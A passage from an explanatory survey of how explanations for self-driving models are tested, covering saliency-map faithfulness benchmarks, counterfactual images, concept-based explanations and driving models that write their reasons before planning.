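A map that ranks the pedestrian first, the tree second and the lights third gets the best insertion score, because the pedestrian alone restores full braking. The same map scores badly on deletion, because the car keeps braking until both the pedestrian and the lights are removed. Swapping the pedestrian and the lights in the ranking changes neither score.

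A planner has no class probability, so Yang and colleagues score how close the trajectory stays to the original. On UniAD, their maps scored 0.78 for insertion and 0.15 for deletion, compared with 0.74 and 0.34 for RISE. This test favours their method because its search optimises much the same measure, using the same masking.

### Images the model never saw

The main objection to both tests is that a photograph full of blank patches is unlike anything in the training data. Hooker and colleagues measured this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. This reduced a classifier's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information the task needed, and the original network failed mainly because the images were unlike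 those it was trained on.

A steep deletion curve may therefore mean that the map found the evidence the network uses, or only that the holes in the image disrupted the network's output. Deletion can also understate a region's importance. If an engineer covers a pedestrian with a black rectangle, a driving model might treat the rectangle as a dark vehicle and keep braking, which would make the pedestrian look unimportant. Kim and Canny's test of blacking out one blob at a time has the same weakness.

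Researchers have proposed several alternatives to blank pixels. Binder and colleagues used patches from a blurred copy of the photograph, which keeps the colours and removes the texture, but a large pedestrian may still be recognisable. Other methods, including the ROAD benchmark, fill the gap with values estimated to fit the image. Transformers divide an image into patches and exchange information between them. An engineer can use attention masking to block a patch inside the network's calculations, so the patch doesn't need a replacement.

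How the test removes parts of the image can determine its result. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared saliency methods on a transformer that classifies breast scans. With black patches, all six class-specific methods had deletion scores between 0.346 and 0.358, and a random ranking scored 0.355, so the test could barely distinguish any method from guessing. With attention masking, the random ranking scored 0.512 and the two best methods scored 0.336. The order of those two also depended on the removal method, though the differences were within the margin of error.

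Their evidence comes from a single classifier that was right on only 57% of 116 test scans. Attention masking is also not a complete solution, since an image with a missing patch may also be out of distribution for a network trained on whole images. But the result is a good reason to distrust any deletion score reported without a random ranking for comparison and a statement of what replaced the pixels.

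### The same output by a different path

Even with a realistic replacement, deletion and insertion measure only the output, so they cannot tell us whether the network reached it in the same way as on the original image. Zhang and McMillan (2025) show in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* that this limitation matters for insertion.

One method adjusts a map directly to get the highest possible insertion score. On ResNet50, a standard image classifier, its maps scored 0.849, while Grad-CAM scored 0.563 and no other existing method scored above 0.566. The maps look like scattered fragments, although by the usual reading of the score they should be by far the most faithful.

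Zhang and McMillan then checked which internal features the network was using. On the original image, they switched off feature maps in the last convolutional block one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss hurt the prediction most, until the probability of the predicted class had fallen below half its starting value. They kept those feature maps switched off, repeated the insertion test and computed

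ρ = insertion score with those feature maps off / ordinary insertion score

For existing methods on ResNet50, ρ was between 0.38 and 0.46. This is roughly what we would expect if the network used the same features for the partly visible image as for the original, since the original prediction also kept a little under half its probability without them. For the optimised maps, ρ was 0.82. Most of their score remained without the features that had supported the original prediction, so the network must have been using other features to recognise the object. Switching off the same number of random feature maps made almost no difference for any method.

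Zhang and McMillan also started the same optimisation from an entirely black image. It made several convolutional networks output the requested class for 93% to 100% of the targets, although the image contained no evidence for any of them. They largely prevented this by blocking adjustments that moved the network's internal activity further from its values on the original image. The strictest version still scored 0.590 for insertion on ResNet50, with a ρ of 0.42.

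The optimised maps had an unusual amount of freedom, so they are not evidence that ordinary saliency maps usually take such detours. Their deletion scores were also worse than those of nearly every other method, so running both tests would have raised suspicion. The internal check is limited too, because switching off feature maps can put a network into a state it never normally reaches, and no particular value of ρ separates faithful maps from unfaithful ones. On a vision transformer, a similar check on image patches did not distinguish the optimised maps from those of two established methods.

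All these experiments used image classifiers. In driving, the result applies most directly to maps made by searching for patches that preserve the trajectory, such as those of Yang and colleagues. A search that chooses whole patches has less room to exploit the network than one that adjusts individual pixels, so the problem may be milder for these maps. Yang and colleagues did not check whether UniAD processes masked images the same way it processes complete ones.

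### Removing the marked pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues addressed the problem of strange images by training a network on them. Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), starts by computing a saliency map for every image in the training and test sets. The engineer replaces the highest-scoring pixels, say the top 50%, with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If the maps correctly identified the useful pixels, the new network should do badly.

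The researchers did this for 18 methods and variants on three collections of photographs, training five networks for each setting. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than removing pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine maps from many noisy copies of the image, did far better than random. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the maps without squaring them first, did worse than a single map.

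After retraining, the engineer is no longer testing the original model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that duplicate evidence can make a good map appear to fail. Suppose a map marks the pedestrian, but the brake lights are just as informative. With the pedestrian's pixels removed, a new network can learn to brake for the lights and lose no accuracy, even if the original network used only the pedestrian. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. For example, a person-shaped hole still reveals that somebody was there.

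In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised for a 2026 workshop), Song, Cha and Seo found a more basic fault in the test. Blurring a saliency map cannot add information about the model, because the blurred map is computed only from the original map. Yet when they blurred existing maps before running the test, scores improved in 74 to 76 of 81 comparisons, depending on the type of blur. On ROAD, a benchmark that replaces removed pixels more carefully, scores improved in 76 to 78.

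The cause seems to be the shape of the holes. When Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph as scattered random pixels, a retrained network was still right 71% of the time. When they removed half as one random rectangle, accuracy fell to 28%, though neither method used a model to choose the pixels. Neighbouring pixels contain much the same information, so a network can work around scattered gaps but not one big gap. Gradient maps are speckled, which may account for part of their poor results in the original study. Low accuracy after retraining therefore shows that the removed pixels were informative about the label, but not that the map used anything in the model to find them.

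### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Experiments only test particular methods and networks. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general limit for methods that are linear and obey completeness, the rule about the total of the scores. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular way of estimating Shapley values, have both properties.

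Three small braking models show the idea. Each has one input, p, the evidence for a pedestrian. Its current value is 0.5 and its baseline is 0.

| Model | Braking at p = 0.5 | Integrated gradients | Gradient | If the evidence rises slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2p up to p = 0.25, then constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Braking stays the same |
| B: p | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Braking increases |
| C: 4p up to p = 0.25, then 1.5 − 2p up to p = 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 | Braking decreases |

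Any complete method must give all three models a score of 0.5, because that is the difference between the current braking and the baseline braking. An engineer who sees only the score cannot tell which of the three models is in the car. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs.

The theorem requires that the input can vary continuously around its present value and that the baseline extends beyond this small range, as a black image normally does. The class of possible models must also include functions that behave in any chosen way near the present input and consist of a few straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Then, for any two ways the model might respond to a small change in one input, no rule based only on that input's score can reliably tell them apart. In the worst case, the rule's rates of correctly identifying the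 two responses add up to at most 1, a total that a coin toss also achieves.

This rules out two common ways of reading such maps, unless the engineer knows something more about the model. A positive score for the pedestrian does not establish that the car would brake harder if the evidence of her were clearer. Nor does a score of zero for the hazard lights establish that the model ignores them, so an engineer cannot point to a dark patch in the map to show that a model does not rely on a false cue. A score can still be read literally, as a share of the difference from the baseline.

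Gradients do distinguish the three models, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that they always can if the change to the input is small enough. Gradients are no use for larger changes, such as the pedestrian disappearing. The impossibility theorem does not cover Grad-CAM, occlusion or RISE, because they are not complete, but that is no evidence that they work.

Because training may never produce a model as odd as C, Bilodeau and colleagues tested real networks, ten for each of eight datasets. On the three image datasets, every method they tried, including plain gradients, performed close to guessing. However, they varied one pixel at a time, and a single pixel seldom matters to an image classifier. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence about a map that highlights a whole pedestrian, although the theorem also applies to groups of inputs.

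Their alternative is to test the model directly by changing the input and running it again. Guaranteeing the result takes many runs. They estimate about 20,000 to detect, with over 90% reliability, whether a model responds to small changes in ten pixels, even assuming a limit on how sharply its output can change. An investigator with a narrower question, such as whether the car would have braked without the hazard lights, can edit out the lights and needs far fewer runs.

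### Saliency statistics as a warning of errors

Yang and colleagues instead asked whether the overall distribution of saliency in a map can indicate that a plan is bad. They reduced each map to three numbers. The entropy measures how evenly saliency is spread over all the pixels of the six cameras, the spatial variance measures how widely it is spread within each camera's image, and the Gini coefficient measures how unequally it is divided among the cameras. They expected a planner that relies on a few small regions to be more fragile.

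They combined the three numbers into a risk score and tested how well it predicted collisions. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen plan with a collision gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen plan without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For comparison, they also predicted collisions from measures of the scene that don't involve the planner's map.

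| Basis for the prediction | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three map statistics | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Number, spread and camera balance of visible objects | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Ten other scene measures | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Those ten and the map statistics | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Three statistics of RISE maps | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

The map statistics did about as well on scenes not used for fitting. They predicted much better than the first set of scene measures, but that set was a weak baseline. Their advantage over the ten other measures, which include the car's speed and the number of objects within five metres, is smaller, at 0.07 on BridgeAD and 0.08 on UniAD. The maps still seem to add useful information, because combining them with the ten measures gives better predictions than the ten alone on all three planners.

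An AUROC of 0.77 is also far from enough for a usable alarm. It does not give the number of false warnings, which depends on how rare collisions are and on the alarm threshold. When Yang and colleagues flagged the riskiest tenth of plans, about 40% of those flagged were among the tenth with the largest average displacement errors. That is four times the rate expected by chance, but most of the flags were still wrong and most of the worst plans were missed.

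Yang and colleagues ran open-loop tests on nuScenes recordings, so a "collision" means that the car's outline along the planned path overlapped the recorded box of an obstacle. They warn against reading the AUROC as a safety certificate.

Predicting errors from the statistics of saliency maps also cannot establish that the maps point to the right objects. If every camera's map were flipped from left to right, saliency on a pedestrian at the right-hand kerb would move to an empty pavement on the left, and the maps would be wrong about what influenced the plan. Their entropy, spatial variance and Gini coefficient would stay the same, and so would the risk predicted from them. A faithful map, meanwhile, might not predict errors at all, since a planner can rely on sensible evidence and still choose a bad path.

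### What passing each test establishes

| Test | What a pass establishes | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Randomising the weights | The map depends on what the network learned | The map may be mostly noise or mark the wrong regions |
| Randomising the labels | The map depends on the link between images and labels that the network learned | The same faults as above |
| Deletion | Covering the marked regions changes the output quickly | The replacement, and not the lost evidence, may have caused the change |
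| Insertion | The marked regions are enough to restore the output | Other evidence may matter too, or the network may reach the output by a different path |
| Internal-path check | The restored output depends largely on features that supported the original one | The check covers selected features in one layer, and no value of ρ counts as a definite pass |
| Removing pixels and retraining | The marked pixels held information that a new network could not easily replace | The original network may not have used them |
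| Predicting errors from map statistics | The shape of the map is associated with errors on the tested recordings | The map may point to the wrong objects |

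## What a saliency map leaves out of a decision

Even a completely faithful saliency map gives only one score for each region of the image. *STEEX*, by Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, points out that such a map can show that a stopped car responded to the traffic light, but not that the red colour was decisive.

### A traffic light, read as red or green

Suppose a car drives through a junction and the saliency map highlights the traffic light. The map can look the same whether the model read a green light correctly or misread a red one as green. The camera recording shows what colour the light was. If it was red, an engineer still has to find out whether the model misread it, and so needs better detection, or read it correctly but drove on because of something else, and so needs better planning.

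When a model drives through a red light, signed scores show whether the light counted for or against driving on. If it counted for driving on, the model probably misclassified it as green, and if it counted against, other evidence outweighed it. Grad-CAM and plain gradient maps leave out the sign.

Even a signed score doesn't show which property of an object mattered. One model might stop only for red lights and another for any traffic light. At a red light, covering the light makes both models drive on, so occlusion gives the light a score of 1 in both maps. At a green light, the score is 0 for the model that stops only for red and still 1 for the other. An engineer can tell the models apart only by comparing maps from scenes that differ in little besides the colour of the light.

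### An empty crossing

Suppose a car drives over a crossing because nobody is on it. If an engineer covers the crossing with a patch of empty road, the car's decision doesn't change, so the crossing's occlusion score is 0. Its gradient is probably close to 0 too, since making the tarmac slightly brighter doesn't make it look like a pedestrian. Both scores are correct, but neither shows that the car would have stopped if someone had been there.

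Some maps might highlight an empty pedestrian crossing because the model has to process that area to establish that no one is there. The reader then can't tell whether the model was checking for people or responding to the painted stripes. Kim and Canny's masking step, which removed such areas from their attention maps, is reasonable for finding what the network steered by, but it can also remove places where the absence of a road sign mattered.

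### The car's own speed

Many driving models receive the car's speed and acceleration as numbers, so a saliency map over the camera image can't show their influence. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) built Ego-MLP, a small network that plans from the car's own motion and a driving command, without cameras. They compared it with the end-to-end models UniAD and VAD on nuScenes recordings.

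| Planner | Average error (m) | Plans with a collision (%) | Plans that hit the kerb (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| UniAD without own motion | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| UniAD with own motion | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD without own motion | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| VAD with own motion | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |

In 73.9% of the nuScenes data the car is driving straight, so carrying on as before is usually right. The cameras did help somewhat, since UniAD's plans hit the kerb about half as often as Ego-MLP's. But when Li and colleagues gave VAD blank images, its perception failed completely and its plans hardly got worse. When they set its speed input to 100 metres per second, its trajectories became wildly impractical. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes this to VAD's design, which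 mixes the car's own motion into the camera features early on.

A saliency map for such a model could still look excellent. Suppose the speed input accounts for 90% of the difference between a plan and its baseline, and all the pixels account for 10%. If the engineer rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, as the PilotNet team did, the car ahead will look as bright as it would if it accounted for the whole difference. The engineer can fix this fairly easily by using integrated gradients to score the speed input as well as the pixels, and printing the speed input's share next to the map.

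A model can also receive speed as text. In *Speed in the Blind Spot*, Winter, Englmeier and Flohr (2026) asked vision-language models whether the car in a driving video was stopped, slow or moving at moderate speed. When the prompt included the true speed, Qwen3-VL's score rose from 40.9 to 82.0, where guessing gives about 33. False speeds made the models' answers much worse, so the text often overrode the video, an effect that a saliency map of the video frames would not show.

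### Cues that work together

Integrated gradients could not distinguish the earlier braking model, for which a pedestrian or brake lights ahead are enough, from one in which the two cues add up. A model that needs both cues gets the same scores too:

| Model | Pedestrian alone | Brake lights alone | Both | Integrated gradients | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cues add up: 0.5p + 0.5b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
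| Either is enough: min(1, p + b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | −1 |
| Both needed: p × b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | +1 |

The last column measures how far the effect of the pair differs from the sum of the separate effects:

interaction = f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

The model that needs both cues would not brake for a pedestrian unless the car ahead was also braking. Occlusion distinguishes these three models, giving each cue a score of 0.5, 0 and 1 respectively. But in a busier scene, covering one object at a time would not show which cues depend on which others, because twenty objects form 190 pairs and a map has only one score per object.

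### When more information makes driving worse

A saliency map can also correctly mark the location of a cue without showing that the cue is an effect of the decision. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two driving models trained on the same recordings of a human driver. One receives images showing both the view through the windscreen and the dashboard, where a lamp lights up whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard hidden.

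In the recordings, the dashboard brake lamp is on in almost every frame in which the human is braking, so the rule "brake if the lamp is on" predicts the human's actions very well. On the road, the lamp lights only when the model brakes, so a model that follows this rule doesn't brake. The model that can't see the dashboard has to learn from the pedestrian instead, and it drives better even though it has less information.

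The lamp is an illustration; the experiments used three Atari games, a simulated hopping robot, and MountainCar, in which a simulated car has to climb a hill. De Haan and colleagues trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with or without the expert's previous action as an extra input. In the Atari games, a small digit on the screen showed that action. All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations held back from training. When the networks acted for themselves, those with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others or never caught up. In Pong, the network that received the digit predicted the expert's actions better but played worse.

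Recorded data alone may not reveal which inputs cause an expert's actions. In MountainCar, the previous action carried 0.654 bits of information about the expert's next action, while the two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits. A method that ranked inputs by how well they predict the next action would have put the previous action, which is not a cause, above one of the true causes.

De Haan and colleagues reproduce results by Wang and colleagues from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Two identical networks learned to drive from an overhead view, and one also received the car's past positions.

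| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance (higher is better) | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The models' ranges overlap for both interventions and collisions, and nobody tested directly whether the model that drove worse was copying its own motion. Still, causal confusion would produce this pattern of better prediction and worse driving.

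Later work calls this copying the "copycat problem". *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) gives the example of a car waiting at a red light. Over a recording of 400 frames, a model that repeats the previous action makes one mistake, when the light turns green and the human accelerates. The model is 99.75% accurate on the recording but never moves on the road. According to *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), the problem arises when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and a model can easily recover the past ones from its inputs. Both conditions are normal in driving, where two consecutive video frames may be enough to work out the last action.

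De Haan and colleagues' remedy trains one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, tries different subsets in the environment, and keeps the one that earns the most reward. In MountainCar and the hopping task, this method found the true causes within tens of attempts, but they did not test it on realistic driving. Other researchers have changed the training. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes how Bansal and colleagues hid the car's past positions in half of the training examples. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) trained a network to predict the car's speed from the image so that it would rely less on the speed input. In November 2026, *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* still called this family of problems a "standing hazard" of imitation learning. Nobody has shown that a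 fix for one case transfers to another. The general remedy is to ask an expert what to do in the situations the model gets into, which is expensive.

A faithful saliency map would have immediately exposed the model's reliance on the dashboard lamp. The engineer would have had to know that the lamp follows the braking, but anyone who drives knows that. The digit in Pong would have been almost as obvious. Copying from video is much harder to spot. The car's motion makes everything in the scene shift between frames, so a map might highlight lane lines, parked cars and the car ahead, just as it would for a model that drives well. If the model copies from a speed input, the map of the image won't show it at all.

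### Changing the picture until the decision changes

A counterfactual image addresses what a map leaves out by showing a scene in which the model would have decided differently. The change should be as small as possible and should mean something to a person. (In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026), by contrast, the scene stays the same and generated video shows what would have followed if the car had acted differently.)

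Searching the pixels directly does not work. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, note that counterfactual explanations are formally equivalent to adversarial examples, which are often tiny changes that flip a network's output and look like nothing to a person. Jacob and colleagues therefore search among the images that a generator G can draw. They look for the code z that minimises

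L_decision(M(G(z)), y) + λ · ‖z − z₀‖²

Here M is the driving model, y is the opposite decision, and z₀ is the code of the original image. The decision term favors a change in the model's output, and the distance term keeps the scene similar to the original.

STEEX first divides the image into 20 kinds of region, such as road, car and traffic light, and gives each kind its own code. It then keeps the outlines fixed and adjusts the codes in 100 small steps. Jacob and colleagues applied STEEX to a network that outputs either "move forward" or "stop or slow down", and to four classifiers of faces. STEEX changed the decision more than 99.5% of the time for all five models.

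In one scene, the network's decision was to stop. STEEX turned the traffic light green and switched off the brake lights of the car ahead, so it was unclear whether both changes were needed to alter the decision. When Jacob and colleagues allowed only the light to change, the network switched to "move forward" even though a stopped car still blocked the way. They also found that green or red gleams on buildings could change the decision. A saliency map might have highlighted the buildings, but it wouldn't have shown that the colour of the gleams mattered.

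STEEX keeps every outline in a scene, so it cannot put a pedestrian on an empty crossing. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removed this limit with a generator that builds a scene from 40 blobs, each with a position, size, shape, angle and appearance. The search can move a blob or switch on one that was absent. For a model that had judged it possible to go left, OCTET moved parked cars closer on that side or, when it could change only the road, added a double line. These changes showed that the decision had depended on the absence of a double line and of parked cars close by on the left.

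Zemni and colleagues also tested whether counterfactual images help people. They trained a network to predict whether the car could turn right and deliberately gave it a flaw, so that cars on the left also influenced its answer. Twenty people studied its decisions with the images and twenty without. On new scenes, the group that had seen the images predicted the network's output correctly 70% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the other group. When asked what they had understood, 65% of the people who had seen the images mentioned the left side, and nobody in the other group did. This is good evidence that the images are better than no explanation, but neither group received saliency maps, so it doesn't show that the images are better than those.

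Samadi, Shirian and colleagues (2023), in *SAFE*, combine the two kinds of explanation. They compute a Grad-CAM map s, with values near 1 in the regions that matter most, and train a generator with a penalty for changes elsewhere:

L_fuse = ‖(x − x′) ⊙ (1 − s)‖₁

where x is the original image, x′ the altered one, and ⊙ multiplies them pixel by pixel. SAFE changed a stop-or-go network's decision 94% of the time, compared with 55% and 56% for two generators without the map. Samadi and colleagues also report more realistic images than STEEX and OCTET, but they copied those methods' scores from papers that used images with four times as many pixels.

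Because SAFE relies on the saliency map, it can miss what the map leaves out. If Grad-CAM gives an empty crossing a low score, the penalty discourages SAFE from adding a pedestrian there. SAFE's changes are also not always minimal. To turn one "stop" into "go", it faded out a pedestrian and a yellow vehicle and turned a street sign into a green light. Samadi and colleagues take such images as a sign that the network had learned relevant features. But the green light alone might have been enough to change the decision, which would be alarming if a pedestrian were still in the road.

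Each of the three methods produces one of many changes that would be enough to flip the decision, and the generated image may contain other changes that nobody notices. Jacob and colleagues mention that regions outside the chosen one can differ slightly, because the generator doesn't reproduce the original exactly. These differences could contribute to the flip. None of the methods changes the speed input. They also explain networks that choose between a few labels or, in one OCTET experiment, mark the drivable road. A planner outputs a trajectory, so applying the methods to one would first require deciding what counts as a different trajectory.

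### Explanations in named concepts

Named concepts can also supply information that a saliency map leaves out. Concept bottleneck models score such concepts and then decide from the scores. *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (2022) applies this approach to driving scenes, using concepts such as "Traffic light is red" and "Obstacle: person" to predict which actions are possible. A high score for "Traffic light is red" indicates the light's color, which highlighting the light on a saliency map does not. A score near zero for "Obstacle: person" can indicate that a crossing is empty.

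This works only for concepts that someone thought to include. *Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (2023) lists the need for concept labels in training as a key limitation. The 2022 model also learns some concepts without labels, which reduces the need for labelling, but a person again has to interpret those concepts, for instance from Grad-CAM maps. The bird classifiers discussed earlier also showed that what a named slot represents can stop matching its name.

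A separate method can add a text explanation to a trained network's decision, but the text may describe the image without explaining the decision. For example, "wet road" can accurately describe a scene even if the wet road had no effect on what the network decided. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) therefore measures how much a classifier's output changes when its internal activity moves slightly in the direction of a concept. This tests the concept's influence, but like any gradient, it could be zero for a pedestrian when the brakes are already fully on, even if the pedestrian is the reason for braking.

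*Explaining vision-based driving models* (Zablocki, 2025) presents GIFT, which tests verbal explanations by changing the scene. GIFT starts with counterfactual images for many scenes. A vision-language model describes what changed in each pair of images, and a language model turns the descriptions into candidate explanations of the network as a whole. For the flawed network that judges right turns, the 13 candidates included dense traffic in the left lane, a wet road and a bright dashboard. An image editor then adds or removes each promising concept, and GIFT measures how often the decision changes. Three of the candidates scored 51%, 45% and 27%.

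With GIFT's explanations, everyone in the test group found the flaw, compared with 65% for counterfactual images alone. The explanations name the left lane outright, which makes this result less surprising. Zablocki, who also worked on STEEX and OCTET, rates GIFT as both highly interpretable and faithful. The editing step makes it more trustworthy than a caption, but an effect of 51% means that editing the concept left about half of the tested decisions unchanged. An editor that adds traffic to the left lane may also hide lane markings or darken the road, so the traffic alone may not account for the measured effect.

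## Driving models that state their reasons in words

GIFT's verbal explanations describe a network in general, but a passenger or an engineer often wants the reason for one decision. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) trained a driving system to give that reason in a sentence. They started from attention maps like those of Kim and Canny, which cannot express a reason such as "the car slowed because the light was red". They also expected passengers to find a spoken sentence more convenient than a replayed map.

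Their system has two networks. A controller predicts acceleration and change of course from video, using an attention layer. A second network, the writer, receives those predictions and the video features and produces a description ("the car slows down") and a reason ("because the light is red"). Kim and colleagues distinguish introspective explanations, which draw on the controller's internal state, from rationalizations, which make sense of the behaviour from outside. To get introspective explanations, they tied the two networks' attention together. In one version, the writer uses the controller's own map. In the other, it has a separate map, and training penalizes the difference:

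penalty = λ · Σ_i α_i · log(α_i / β_i)

Here α_i is the controller's attention to location i, β_i is the writer's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If both attend only to the traffic light, the penalty is zero. If the writer instead puts only half its attention on the light, the penalty is 0.69λ.

The two networks may attend to the same part of the image but use different properties of it. The controller might slow for any traffic light, while the writer detects the colour and adds "red". The sentence also has no effect on the driving, because the controller has already chosen its commands.

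The training sentences came from people who watched 6,984 video clips covering over 77 hours of driving and imagined themselves as driving instructors. They typed what the driver did and, separately, why. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these reasons are often an observer's rationalizations, and that nobody can obtain a true record of the controller's reasons to train on. Aligning the attention maps generally brought the model's sentences closer to the human ones, which is evidence that the explanations are plausible but only indirect evidence that they are faithful.

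### Writing the reason before choosing the trajectory

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write the reason first, so it can affect the driving. As NVIDIA (2025) describes in *Alpamayo-R1*, a vision-language model reads the camera images and the car's recent motion, then writes a short "chain of causation". For example, it might write that the car should nudge right because a stopped truck blocks the left of the lane. A separate decoder then produces 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, which define the trajectory for about the next six seconds. It starts from random values a and repeatedly corrects them:

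a ← a + δ · v(a, o, reason)

Here o stands for the images and the car's motion, v is the correction the decoder has learned to make, and δ is the step size. The decoder has access to both the written reason and o at every step, so it can respond to a pedestrian in the images regardless of what the reason contains.

NVIDIA built its training set from 700,000 video segments. Each reason had to name a driving decision, such as "yield" or "lane change", from a fixed list and cite only causes visible in the two seconds before the decision. The time limit prevents a common fault in earlier datasets, where the text cited events that had not happened yet. People wrote some of the reasons, and vision-language models such as GPT-5 wrote others. Both also saw the next six seconds of driving, to identify which decision the driver had made. These labels follow stricter rules than those of Kim and colleagues,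 but they still record an observer's view of why someone else drove that way.

NVIDIA claims that the reasoning improves driving as well as explaining it. On difficult recordings, the company sampled six trajectories per scene and measured the average error of the closest one. The error was 0.994 metres for a model trained only on trajectories, 0.928 for one that also named its manoeuvres, and 0.868 for one that wrote full reasons. About half of the improvement came with the manoeuvre names alone. In 75 simulated scenarios, the share in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, a difference well within the margins of error.

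These comparisons are between models that were trained differently, so they don't show that the sentence affects how the car drives. Learning to write reasons could improve the internal features that the decoder uses, even if the decoder doesn't use the sentence itself. Generating the text also takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds the model needs for each plan.

NVIDIA found that imitation alone often produced reasons that did not match the trajectory, so it added reinforcement learning. For one reward, a second model graded the written reason from 0 to 5 against the reference. Another reward was 1 if the manoeuvre in the text matched the acceleration and steering in the trajectory, and 0 otherwise.

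| Training | Grade of the text | Match between text and trajectory | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| With a reward for the text | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| With rewards for the text and the match | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |
| With a safety reward as well | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m |

Rewarding only the quality of the stated reasons made the text more convincing but less accurate about what the car would do. The matching reward corrected this, but it tests only whether the text describes the right manoeuvre. If a model brakes for a van's hazard lights and writes that it is slowing for a pedestrian, the text still matches the trajectory. The grading model would also give the text a high score, since a human observer would have named the pedestrian.

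### Editing the stated reason

An experimenter can test whether the sentence steers the car by changing only the sentence. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (October 2026) did this for four published models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They tested Alpamayo-R1; its successor, Alpamayo-1.5; AutoVLA, which writes a longer chain of reasoning and then its trajectory as a series of coded movements; and ORION, which answers questions about the scene before it plans. ORION's planner receives a summary of the model's internal activity, not the words themselves.

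They let each model write its reason, edited the text, and had the model produce a new trajectory. Three of the edits changed the decision stated in the text. In the first, a language model rewrote the decision, for instance from "nudge right" to "nudge left". In the second, a template negated it, and in the third, they replaced it with a decision from a different scene. Two other edits removed the content by deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length.

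A network may react to any change of wording, so they also paraphrased each reason without altering its meaning. For an edit T, they report

effect of T = distance(trajectory after T, original) − distance(trajectory after paraphrase, original)

If a rewritten decision moves the trajectory by 0.8 metres on average and a paraphrase moves it by 0.2, the effect is the difference, 0.6 metres. For scale, the trajectory's displacement was also measured with the cameras blanked. The table gives average displacements in metres. The DriveLM set has 799 scenes and the PhysicalAI-AV set has 349.

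| Model and test set | Text deleted | Filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
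| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. Rewriting ORION's decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. In Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, deleting the reason made almost no difference, while all three changes to the decision moved the trajectory. The largest of these effects was 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasons and driving are weakly coupled.

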